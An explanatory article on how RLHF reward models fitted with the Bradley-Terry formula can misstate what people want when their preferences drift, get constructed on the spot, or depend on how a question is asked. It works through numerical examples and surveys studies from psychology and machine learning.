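# How a learned reward can misstate what people want when their preferences change

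## How comparison answers become a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good result. People compare pairs of the system's outputs and pick the better one. A statistical model fitted to their picks estimates a reward, which is a number for how good a person considers an outcome. Further training then pushes the system towards outputs with high rewards. The model usually treats every pick as a noisy measurement of a single, fixed reward. But people's answers change as they gain experience, so the learned reward can misstate what they want.

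In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT in February 2025 for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem keeps strict rhyme and ends with the fish meeting each day "with love and grace". The other has looser lines, mentions a three-second memory, and has the fish wondering what lies beyond the wall. Unlike a question about who is president, a request for a poem has no right answer, so a developer who wants better poems has to ask a person, called a rater, to read both and give a comparison answer. Suppose the rater picks the rhyming one.

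### From a pick to a number

That pick goes into a dataset as the prompt, the chosen poem and the rejected poem. The record leaves out the rater's reasons, which might have been the rhyme, the cheerfulness or a dislike of the memory line. The standard format also omits the date of the pick.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected such answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, gave them detailed instructions and asked them to rank between four and nine replies to each prompt. Ranking four replies yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so about 33,000 prompts produced many more comparisons.

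To get from pairs to rewards, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the chance that a rater picks reply A over reply B:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward of A, and the logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the probability that A is preferred to B is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's reward rises further above B's. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling* that only the difference between the rewards matters. Adding 5 to every reward, for example, leaves every probability unchanged.

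The fit then looks for the reward function that makes the recorded answers as probable as possible, a procedure that statisticians call maximum likelihood. Since the probabilities of independent answers multiply, it is easier to maximise the sum of their logarithms:

log-likelihood = Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

with one term for each comparison answer.

Suppose 100 answers come in on the goldfish poems, 73 for the rhyming poem A and 27 for B. Let d = r(A) − r(B). The log-likelihood is then 73 log σ(d) + 27 log(1 − σ(d)), which is −69.3 at d = 0, −58.3 at d = 1 and −66.7 at d = 2. Its slope, 73 − 100σ(d), is zero when σ(d) = 0.73, so the log-likelihood peaks at d = log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 0.99. The fitted reward difference is therefore the logarithm of the odds that a rater will prefer A. On this scale, 50 picks in 100 mean a difference of 0, 88 mean about 2 and 95 mean about 3. If all 100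 picks were for A, the fitted difference would be infinite, which is one reason practitioners constrain the fit.

Developers don't collect 100 answers on every pair. In practice, r is the output of a neural network, usually a language model with a new last layer that produces a single number, and fitting r means adjusting the network so that its numbers predict the raters' answers. A preference for one rhyming poem can therefore raise the scores of rhyming poems that no rater has read. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well a learned reward predicts the choices of new raters. They split their raters into five groups, trained a reward on four of them, and used it to predict the choices of the fifth. It predicted 69.6% of the new raters' choices correctly, compared with 72.4% for raters whose answers it was trained on. The experiment did not test whether the reward's accuracy changes over time.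 The network's input is a prompt and a reply, with no information about who is judging or when.

The last stage trains the policy, the rule the system uses to choose its actions. For a chatbot, the policy gives the probability of each possible reply to a prompt. OpenAI's procedure repeatedly drew a prompt at random, had the chatbot write a reply, scored the reply with the learned reward, and adjusted the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Raters took no part in this stage. A penalty, with a weight usually written β, keeps the policy close to the model it started from, because the learned reward is reliable only on text similar to what raters compared.

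The size of β determines how strongly a reward difference affects the chatbot's output. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the optimal policy, which implies that the policy multiplies the starting odds of A against B by e^(d/β). For the goldfish poems, with d close to 1, β = 1 raises the odds of the rhyming poem about 2.7-fold. With β = 0.1, the odds rise roughly 22,000-fold, and the chatbot almost never writes the poem that the other 27 people preferred. A modest error in d can therefore change the output a good deal when β is small.

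### What the fit takes for granted

Anyone who treats r as what the rater wants has accepted three claims, which together make up the fixed-reward assumption:

- The person has a reward.
- That reward stays the same across all the data.
- One stable rule, plus random noise, turns the reward into answers.

These can fail separately, and the failures call for different remedies.

It is an idealisation to say that a person has a reward function. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard rater as someone "assumed to have desires consistent with some reward function", and doubt that a reward function can represent human values well. The assumption can be partly tested. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, then A's must be 2 higher than C's, and the rater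 should pick A over C about 88 times in 100. No reward function fits a person who consistently picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that preferences can form cycles like this when the options are complex. Some behavioural economists go further and argue that preferences are just a convenient way to measure people's habits, norms and duties together, and don't exist separately in the person.

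The formula treats preferences as constant because r doesn't depend on the date, so answers from January and June count as two measurements of the same number. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) state in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that the Bradley-Terry model assumes the process behind the data is stationary, meaning that it doesn't change over time. Lambert traces this assumption to control engineering and early reinforcement learning, the fields that supplied the training algorithms. In those fields, a given action in a given situation returns a fixed number, much like points in a game.

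In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the learned reward kept changing during training as new answers arrived, and the researchers chose training algorithms that could cope with the changes. But each update fitted all the comparisons collected so far, early and late together, as evidence about the same underlying reward. Updating the estimate therefore did not relax the assumption that the underlying reward was fixed.

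The fitted reward also depends on the assumed rule for how rewards produce answers. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one option is far better. If a rater picks A 73 times in 100, their version gives a reward difference of about 1.13, while the plain formula gives 0.99. The fitted reward can also change when the rater's way of answering shifts partway through the data, even if their taste stays the same. If half of a tired rater's answers become coin flips, the share for A falls from 73% to about 62%, and the difference fitted with the plain formula drops to 0.47.

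A stable rule can also mislead. Casper and colleagues give an example with two kinds of action. The first is always worth 1 to the rater. The rater recognises the second as worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks it and scores it at 0 in the rest. The first wins 60% of comparisons, so the fit ranks it higher, although the second is worth more on average.

The noise term also has to account for whatever the formula cannot express, including disagreement between people. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. If they all shared one reward and every pair had the same reward difference, each rater would have to pick the better reply about 84% of the time to produce that figure, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.6. But the rate of agreement would be the same if 84 of every 100 raters always preferred one kind of reply and the other 16 always preferred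 the opposite. A single reward fitted to everybody's picks comes out the same in both cases. Casper and colleagues object that current techniques model such differences as noise, so the majority's preference prevails.

### Fitting the policy directly

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. Its derivation suggests that DPO still relies on the assumptions above, even though no reward appears in the training code.

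It starts from the policy that would be optimal for some reward r under the usual penalty. Write π(y|x) for the probability of reply y to prompt x under that policy, and π₀(y|x) for the same probability under the starting model. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The term Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, and it is too expensive to compute for a language model. It depends on the prompt alone, however, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two replies to the same prompt. So Z(x) cancels. What remains is a likelihood in which the policy's own probabilities stand where the rewards used to stand, and ordinary training can maximise it on a stored set of comparison answers:

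log-likelihood = Σ log σ(β log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])

For the goldfish poems, the maximum occurs where the expression inside σ equals 0.99, the same number as before. The policy's probabilities still encode a reward, and Rafailov and colleagues describe the procedure as equivalent to fitting a Bradley-Terry model in other variables. They also assume that a hidden reward generates the answers and that the dataset is static. DPO therefore removes a stage of engineering but keeps all three claims. Son and colleagues group it with the older methods because in each, the explicit or implicit reward does not change with time, so real changes in preference look like errors in the data.

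### Origins and present use

Bradley and Terry published the formula in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

Christiano and colleagues brought learning a reward from comparisons into modern reinforcement learning because their systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to score all of it would have been too expensive. They instead fitted a reward to a small number of answers and used that reward to do the scoring. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long, of simulated robots or Atari games, and took three to five seconds over each comparison. Feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions was enough for most of the tasks, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a backflip.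 Five years later, InstructGPT applied the method to general instructions in ordinary language. Raters preferred the replies of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Preference data are still used in training in 2026, alongside newer methods such as rewards for answers that a program can check. Google's July summary of the data behind its Gemini models (Google, 2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* both list human-preference data next to instruction-tuning and reinforcement-learning data. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection". The large companies mostly keep secret how they process these answers. Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on pairwise judgements and reduces each one to a chosen and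 a rejected answer for the Bradley-Terry fit, even where the rater used a graded scale.

Some training runs collect no new answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training a language model, takes its reward from a public reward model. It uses prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, but not the dataset's human picks. *Rufus-Air* uses this method instead of DPO because the reward then applies to the replies that the policy is currently writing. Any human answers used to train the reward model predate the new policy. Reusing a reward model saves the expense of collecting new answers and is easy to reproduce, but it lengthens the time that the reward has to stay the same.

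A fixed reward is appealing because answers are expensive and it lets developers use all of them, however old. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at around $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away, and the chapter on preference data in Manning's edition of the textbook lists cost and operational complexity among the main difficulties. With 100 answers on the goldfish poems, the standard error of the fitted difference is about 0.23. Splitting the answers into ten monthly batches and fitting each separately raises the error for any one month to about 0.71. That is nearly as large as the difference itself, so a developer who allowed for change in this simple way would mostly be measuring noise.

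A fixed reward also gives the policy one target. Training needs a single score for each reply, and the guarantees in reinforcement learning theory apply to a reward that doesn't change. If the reward depended on the date, the developer would have to decide whether the chatbot should follow a rater's judgement from January or from June, and the comparison answers don't determine which.

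## How experience changes the answers people give

A rater who picks one poem in January and the other in June may have made a mistake one of those times, and the noise term in the Bradley-Terry model accounts for such mistakes. But experience also changes people's answers, for different reasons, and the reason determines whether there was ever a fixed reward to estimate.

### Four reasons for a changed answer

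Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, imagine a man shopping for his first pushchair. He can't tell whether a heavy one is better because it is stable or worse because it is hard to steer. Suppose he picks a heavy model, then switches after reading a safety test in which light models tipped over no more often. He has learned a fact about pushchairs, but all along he wanted one that stays upright and steers easily. A fixed reward can therefore describe what he wants, as long as it scores those outcomes and not the models in the shop. A reward learned from his early picks is mistaken if it gives points for weight.

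People's answers can also change as they learn about the task. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. A rater who finds out halfway through what the instructions mean by "helpful" will start answering differently, even though their preferences haven't changed.

Suppose someone who has never eaten coriander orders a dish full of it, finds that it tastes of soap, and avoids it from then on. She would have disliked it all along, so she too has a fixed reward, although she didn't know it before she tried the dish. She was still learning what she likes, and models of how people learn can sometimes recover the reward from such changing answers. A learned reward that reproduces her early guesses is mistaken.

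Hoeffler and Ariely describe beer as a case where experience changes what people like, rather than helping them discover what they liked all along. Many people start with light, sweet beers and move on to heavier, more bitter ones because the balance of sweet and bitter that suits them changes. With this kind of preference drift, a drinker has a reward at each date but no single reward across all of them. A learned reward can therefore fit the novice and misdescribe the same person ten years later, so whether it is mistaken depends on the date.

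In the remaining case, a market researcher stops a shopper in the street and asks which of two typefaces looks better on a yoghurt pot. She will probably name one, though she had no view until she was asked. Her answer is a constructed preference, which she put together on the spot from whatever stood out to her. No reward existed before the question, but a reward learned from her answer could still fail to predict what she would say if asked again in the same way. It would be more seriously wrong if a developer treated it as a want that would stay the same when the question changed.

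A single reversed choice is compatible with all of these explanations, and some cases are hard to classify even with the full history. Perhaps beer drinkers discover that they liked bitterness all along. One test is whether someone who judged their own first glass carefully would have noticed the liking. The answer is clear for coriander and apparently the opposite for beer. But the test assumes that there is a hidden taste to discover, and *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) criticises the notion of an "inherent" preference as unclear.

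### Preferences that depend on the question

Some of the best evidence for constructed preferences comes from experiments that gave people almost no new experience between answers. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 male undergraduates to choose between pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs were almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

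Anyone with a fixed reward for bets should ask more for the one they chose. Yet 127 of the students put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Two further experiments changed the kind of price and the stakes:

| Experiment | Participants | Price and stakes | Chose safer bet, priced riskier one higher | Chose riskier bet, priced safer one higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
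| I | 173 | Selling price, imaginary | 42.5% of pairs | 3.1% |
| II | 66 | Buying price, imaginary | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| III | 14 | Selling price, real money | 32.1% | 4.8% |

If the students had simply been equally careless in both tasks, the two kinds of inconsistency would have been equally common. The students were not indifferent either. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of their preferences at an average of 2.94 on a four-point scale, and they felt just as strongly about choices they later contradicted. In the third experiment, each student made every choice three times, with a reminder of the earlier answers before the last one, and then played the bets for up to $8.

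Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the pattern to how people answer the two questions. Someone setting a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards, usually too little. Someone choosing between bets has no such starting point, so the odds and the possible loss matter more. The second experiment supports this account. The size of the possible win affected prices but had almost no relation to choices, while the size of the possible loss affected choices but not prices. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* later reported reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino as well.

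The Bradley-Terry formula shows roughly how this would affect a learned reward. In the first experiment, students chose the safer bet in 51% of pairs, which gives a reward difference of 0.04 in its favour. They priced it higher in only 11.6% of pairs. If each pair of prices is treated as a comparison answer, the difference becomes 2.03 in favour of the riskier bet. The people and the bets are the same in both cases, and collecting more answers of either kind would not remove the discrepancy.

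Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering. Theories of rational choice require what he calls procedure invariance: equivalent ways of asking should produce the same ordering of the options. If the orderings differ, it is unclear in what sense the preference exists. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change Through Choice*, describe a person who would pay 20p to avoid a pain and, a few minutes later, 40p to avoid the same pain. On one interpretation they discuss, people try to be consistent but have no absolute scale for such experiences, so their consistency doesn't carry over from one context to the next. Even trying an experience may not tell people whether they like it. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, report three studies in which some people who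 had already tried an experience had no prior sense of whether it was good or bad.

Survey researchers found a more extreme version of the problem earlier. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was very low, and Ghafouri and colleagues describe many of the answers as essentially random. People without an opinion may answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option can dramatically shift the distribution of answers.

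Asking people the same question twice should help distinguish preference drift from answers given without an opinion. If preferences drift, a person's two answers should agree less often when they are a year apart than when they are a week apart. Someone who has no opinion and picks between two options at random will give the same answer about half the time, however long the gap. Neither pattern can be observed if each question is asked only once.

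Ghafouri and colleagues expect raters' picks to reflect stable preferences where one reply is clearly better. They see the problem in judgements about matters such as harm, political neutrality or emotional support. They also accept that a constructed preference can carry information. If a rater picks A in 75% of contexts, a reward difference of about 1.1 is a fair summary of a weak leaning. It becomes misleading if the picks depend on the order of the replies or surface wording, because the learned reward then represents a feature of the question as something people value.

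### What repeated choosing does

Hoeffler and Ariely propose that people construct preferences when a subject is new to them and develop stable ones with practice. In one of their studies, 39 students each made twelve choices among three microwave ovens from a set of six, then rated all six. A choice counted as a violation if the student later rated one of the other two ovens on offer higher. Violations fell from 60% of choices in the first half to 49% in the second. The students also chose faster and grew more confident about how much price, power and capacity mattered to them.

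The students' consistency was low at first and only moderate after practice, given that someone picking at random among three ovens would violate their later ratings about two times in three. The decline in violations could equally reflect tastes that drifted steadily or tastes that settled, because the ratings came last and the later choices were closer to them in time. The gains in speed and confidence fit settling better, but they don't rule out some drift.

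Confidence is a doubtful guide in any case. In another of their studies, 84 students listened to unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and the points they earned. Some warmed up on easy choices between two equally loud and long noises that earned different points, while others warmed up on choices with real trade-offs. All then compared ten new noises in every possible pair and divided 100 points among them. The students who had the easy warm-up expressed much stronger preferences, yet the total number of violations did not differ significantly between the two groups. A developer who gave more weight to confident raters might therefore be favoring those who had started with easy choices.

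Choosing might also change a preference. In a standard experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls, which psychologists took as evidence that people convince themselves they prefer what they chose. Chen and Risen (2010) showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the gap between the two ratings can widen even if nobody's preferences change.

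Suppose a person's true liking for two posters is 6 and 4 out of 10, but a noisy first rating puts both at 5. She then picks the one she likes more, which reveals a difference that the first ratings missed. Her second ratings will average about 6 and 4, so the gap grows from 0 to 2 even though her preferences have not changed. Chen and Risen tested this by having people complete both ratings before they chose. The gap still widened in favour of the item they later chose, although the choice could not have caused it. Choosing may still change preferences, but a before-and-after comparison overstates the change when the researcher uses the choice to sort the items into chosen and rejected.

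### Models of a moving taste

Going beyond before-and-after comparisons requires a model of how tastes change. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, build three such models for recommendation systems, each based on an effect from psychology. In each model, a list of numbers π_t describes the user's taste at time t, and another list v describes an item. The user's rating of the item is the inner product ⟨π_t, v⟩ plus noise.

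Mere exposure is the tendency to like what is familiar. In an experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, viewers rated the shape of fictitious products about 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale for each additional viewing. It is hard to think of a fact about a rectangle that the viewers could have been learning, which makes this one of the cleaner examples of an acquired taste. When the experimenter drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain shrank to 0.03 points. The model moves the taste a fixed fraction γ of the way towards whatever the user has just seen:

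π_{t+1} = π_t + γ(v_t − π_t)

Suppose a user's taste for sport is −0.5, every sports video has the value 1, and γ = 0.1. Her taste rises to just above zero after four videos and to about 0.48 after ten, whether or not she enjoyed them.

In operant conditioning, good and bad results change a user's tastes. The user compares each item with what past ratings have led her to expect. A pleasant surprise moves her taste towards the item, and a disappointment moves it towards the item's opposite. Bigger surprises of either kind move it further. In simulations where the system always recommends the item with the highest predicted rating, this model produces cycles. The user's liking rises until her expectations catch up, and then a small disappointment starts a decline. She ends up bored with everything until something new surprises her. Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycles in the psychological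 literature and say their formula may be at fault.

Hedonic adaptation is the return of satisfaction to a usual level. Participants in one experiment saw paintings for three periods of 15 seconds, and their happiness with them fell by about 12 points out of 100. Here the model pulls the taste towards a constant baseline π̄, regardless of what the user sees:

π_{t+1} = π_t + γ(π̄ − π_t)

With γ = 0.1, about half of any departure from the baseline disappears within seven steps. A developer could reasonably treat the baseline as a fixed reward and the departures as temporary. Under mere exposure, preferences have no baseline to return to, and whoever selects the items, including an AI system, also influences what people come to like.

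Curmei and colleagues did not fit the models to data from real users, so the formulas show what each effect could do rather than how strong it is in practice. They also assume that users have preferences even about items they have never seen, so the models do not cover the shopper with the yoghurt pot.

### Can a richer fixed reward absorb the change?

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, would deny that any of this requires a change of taste. They propose treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explaining changes in behaviour through prices and incomes, broadly defined. Their main example is Alfred Marshall's observation that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become.

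In their account, people want music appreciation (M) and other things (Z). They produce appreciation from listening time (t) and a skill (S), which earlier listening builds up. At age j:

U = U(M, Z), where M_j = M(t_j, S_j) and S_j = h(M_{j−1}, M_{j−2}, …)

In Stigler and Becker's account, the utility function U never changes. As people become more skilled at listening to music, they get more appreciation from each hour, so they consume more of it. With heroin, by contrast, past use reduces the euphoria from each dose, and the user takes more to make up for it. Stigler and Becker treat fashion as a constant desire for social distinction, which requires new clothes whenever other people catch up.

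Applied to learned rewards, the proposal replaces r(x), the reward of option x, with a richer function R(x, H), where H is the person's past experience. The novice and the seasoned beer drinker then share one fixed R and differ only in H. This can always be done, because nobody's history is the same on two dates, and so any sequence of changing rewards can be written as one function of option and history. Even mere exposure fits. Applying its formula n times gives

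π_n = (1 − γ)^n π_0 + γ[v_{n−1} + (1 − γ)v_{n−2} + … + (1 − γ)^{n−1} v_0]

which is a fixed rule that takes as its input the starting taste and everything the user has seen. One description has a drifting taste and the other a constant reward, and they predict exactly the same answers.

Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis has no direct proof and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. They use it to predict, for example, that the young will adapt more than the old to a permanent change in the economy, because the old have more skills tied to the earlier economy and fewer years in which to benefit from new ones. Their view fits standard models of rational choice, which Dietrich and List (2011) observe have no place for genuine preference change. In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley (2009) replies that the assumptions needed to keep tastes fixed can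 be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace.

In practice, a developer can estimate R(x, H) only from data that include H, and the standard record of a comparison answer leaves it out. A video service may log everything a user watches on it, but it can't log what she watches elsewhere. Even with a complete history, the developer would need to restrict R, for example by assuming a single γ, because an unrestricted R has as many unknowns as a separate reward for every date. To account for preference reversals, H would also have to include the form of the question. R would then describe how people answer questions, and the developer still wouldn't know whether to train on the choices or the prices.

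Suppose the developer somehow learned R completely. A system that orders beer for a newcomer would still have to decide whether to use the newcomer's present H or the one they would have after ten years of drinking. Stigler and Becker have an answer of a kind, which is to add up utility over the person's whole life. But comparison answers can't supply that sum. Add to R any quantity c(H) that depends on history alone. It cancels when a person compares two options,

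[R(A, H) + c(H)] − [R(B, H) + c(H)] = R(A, H) − R(B, H)

so every comparison answer remains exactly as probable as before, just as Z(x) dropped out in the derivation of DPO. Yet c(H) affects whether the seasoned drinker is better off than the novice, and therefore whether the taste was worth acquiring. Asking people whether they would like to acquire it doesn't settle the matter, because they have to answer from one history or the other.

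Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, raise the same question about people who change their minds over which of two patients should receive a kidney. An AI system could follow the earlier judgement, the later one, an average of the two, or neither. Keswani and colleagues think the right choice depends on whether the change is arbitrary or the person has adopted new values. A fixed R treats an answer given when tired and one given after a month of reflection alike, as two more entries in H.

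## What a single fixed reward learns from a person who has changed

A beer drinker who has moved from sweet lager to bitter stout has a different reward at each date. A developer who ignores the dates and fits one reward to all the drinker's answers, which is called a pooled fit, still gets a number for every beer. The fitting procedure determines each number, so we can calculate how far it is from the drinker's original reward for that beer and from her current one.

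### One pair of options

Let d_t be the lead of lager (A) over stout (B) at date t, so that she picks A with probability σ(d_t). Suppose the developer has N answers about this pair, K of them for A. The log-likelihood of a single difference d is

K log σ(d) + (N − K) log(1 − σ(d))

The dates have dropped out. Two records with the same K and N give the same fit, whatever order the answers came in. As with the goldfish poems, the maximum is where σ(d) = K/N. In a large record K/N approaches the average choice rate p̄ = Σ w_t σ(d_t), where w_t is the share of the answers given at date t. So

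fitted difference = log [p̄ / (1 − p̄)]

The pooled fit averages the choice rates, then converts the average into a reward. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) arrive at the same kind of average for raters whose mood or attention varies during the work. In their case, the rater's unrecorded state takes the place of the date.

Suppose her reward for lager is 2 higher than for stout in the early period and 1 lower in the late period, and 70% of her answers come from the early period. She picks lager 88.1% of the time early and 26.9% of the time late. Across all her answers, she picks it 0.7 × 88.1% + 0.3 × 26.9% = 69.7% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.83. The learned reward is therefore 0.83 higher for lager than for stout, although she now prefers stout.

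This also differs from the average of her rewards, which would be 1.1, because the logistic curve flattens at both ends, so a strong preference moves the choice rate less than its size would suggest. The pooled fit and the average reward can even rank the two beers differently. If lager led by 3 for 30% of the answers and trailed by 1 for the rest, its average lead would be 0.2, but the pooled fit would put stout ahead by 0.1.

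In the main example, the fitted reward puts lager first, although she now prefers stout, whenever more than about 38% of the answers are early. A developer with 700 early answers would need more than 1,150 late ones for the fit to put stout first. Collecting more answers in the same proportions only makes the wrong estimate look more precise. With 1,000 answers, the usual standard error is 0.07, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.97. That interval contains neither of lager's actual leads, early or late. If the developer trains a policy with β = 0.1, the fitted lead of 0.83 multiplies the odds of lager about 4,200-fold, though she would now choose stout 73 times in 100.

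An average choice rate lies between the lowest and highest rates that went into it, so the fitted difference in reward between two options lies between the smallest and largest differences she ever had. With only two options, the fitted order was therefore right at some date, but with three, it may not match the order she held at any date.

### An order that was never right

Add a wheat beer (C), and let her rewards be as follows:

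| | Lager (A) | Stout (B) | Wheat beer (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Late | 0 | 2 | 1 |

She prefers wheat beer to lager by 1 at both dates. Suppose the developer compares lager with stout only at the early date, and stout with wheat beer only at the late date. She picks lager over stout 88.1% of the time, a difference of 2, and stout over wheat beer 73.1% of the time, a difference of 1. The pooled fit adds these differences and puts lager above wheat beer by 3. It therefore predicts that she would choose lager over wheat beer 95% of the time, but she would choose it only 27% of the time at either date.

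Nothing in the data contradicts the fit, because two differences are enough to reproduce two choice rates exactly. The fit would also predict held-out answers to the same two questions as well as any model could. The usual standard error doesn't reveal the error either. With 100 answers to each question, it is 0.38 for the lager–wheat difference, and the true value is more than ten standard errors from the estimate.

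The error comes entirely from stout. Write r₁ for the early rewards and r₂ for the late ones. The fitted difference between lager and wheat beer is

[r₁(A) − r₁(B)] + [r₂(B) − r₂(C)]

and because her true preference between A and C never changed, this exceeds the truth by the amount that stout rose relative to wheat beer between the two dates. Stout went from 3 below wheat beer to 1 above it, a rise of 4, and the fit is off by 4. She changed her mind about one beer, and the learned reward is wrong about two others.

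RLHF can produce something close to this design, even though no developer would choose it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of learned voting rules, notes that the model changes as the data come in. If each batch compares replies from the current version of a chatbot, people judge one set of replies early on and a different set later. The two sets are connected only by what they share, such as a reply that appears in both or a feature like length that the reward network has learned to score. A change in how people feel about that shared reply or feature then distorts comparisons between early and late replies.

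In *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, Han, Luo and Xu (2026) study how such connections affect accuracy when preferences stay fixed. They treat each comparison as a wire in a network and bound the error for any pair partly by the "effective resistance" between its members. Here, A and C are joined by two wires in series, so the sampling errors of both links add up. Extra routes between A and C would lower the resistance. The bound assumes that all the answers come from one set of rewards, so it covers sampling error but not the error that comes from stout.

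Asking her to choose between lager and wheat beer would expose the problem. She would pick wheat beer 73% of the time, so the record would have lager beating stout, stout beating wheat beer and wheat beer beating lager. Her preferences never formed a cycle on any date, and this one appears only because the record mixes dates. With equal numbers of answers to the three questions, the fit predicts that she picks lager over wheat beer 55% of the time, when she actually does so 27% of the time. Anyone who checked the prediction against her answers would find the discrepancy. But the extra question wouldn't correct the reward, which would still wrongly put lager ahead of wheat beer, by 0.20.

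Repeating a question later also gives a warning, if someone compares the answers from the two dates. Asked again about lager and stout, she would pick lager 12% of the time instead of 88%. If the developer pools equal numbers of answers from the two rounds, the rate is 50%. The learned reward again fits perfectly, but it still puts lager ahead of wheat beer, now by 1. If the developer repeats the other question too, with both asked equally often at both dates, the pooled fit correctly puts wheat beer ahead of lager, but only by 0.45, when the true gap is 1. Asking both questions at a single date, early or late, would recover the full gap.

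### The date as a hidden variable

These examples are small enough to solve by hand. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more general result. It studies "hidden context", which is anything that affects a person's answers but isn't an input to the learned reward, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following. It also mentions preferences that depend on the day of the week or the month of the year when the fit ignores the date.

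They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit to such data ranks the options by Borda count, after a voting rule in which a candidate earns points for every rival that a voter places lower. Here the Borda count of an option is the average probability that it wins against the other options, averaged over the hidden context as well. The theorem has conditions:

- The answers are unlimited in number.
- The developer draws the pairs uniformly at random.
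- The fit may give each option any reward at all, without the restrictions that a neural network imposes.

The proof is short. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, give a version of it for leaderboards that rank chatbots by users' votes. At the maximum of the likelihood, the slope with respect to each option's reward is zero, and this means that the model predicts exactly as many wins for each option as the data contain:

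Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

where both sums run over the other options c, and p(a, c) is the share of answers that favour a over c. Now add one half to each side, as if a also competed against itself. The left side becomes the sum of σ(x − r(c)) over all the options, evaluated at x = r(a). That is the same increasing function of x for every option. So an option with more wins must have a higher fitted reward.

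Suppose a person compares three replies, X, Y and Z, and always answers according to her current ranking. For the first 60% of her answers she ranks them X, Y, Z, and after that Y, Z, X. X beats Y in 60% of their comparisons and Z in 60%, so its average is 60%. Y beats X only 40% of the time but always beats Z, so its average is 70%. The fitted reward therefore ranks Y first, although X wins a majority against each of the others. Voting theorists call X a Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists the failure to choose such an option among the known defects of Borda count.

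Here the fitted reward matches her present favourite. But if the developer leaves Z out of the comparisons, the fitted reward ranks X above Y. Her view of X and Y is the same either way, so the match depended on Z being in the dataset.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also restate an option's Borda count as the share of options the person likes less than it, averaged over the values of the hidden context. When the hidden context is the date, a pooled fit orders options by their average percentile rank over the period. How much she cared at each date affects this order only through the ranks.

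The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to university. Information about a grant for poor students is a slight nuisance to the rich majority and very valuable to the rest. It has a high average value but a low Borda count, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The same could happen with one person. If a student finds reminders of exam dates mildly annoying for ten months and badly needs them for two, a pooled reward would score reminders low.

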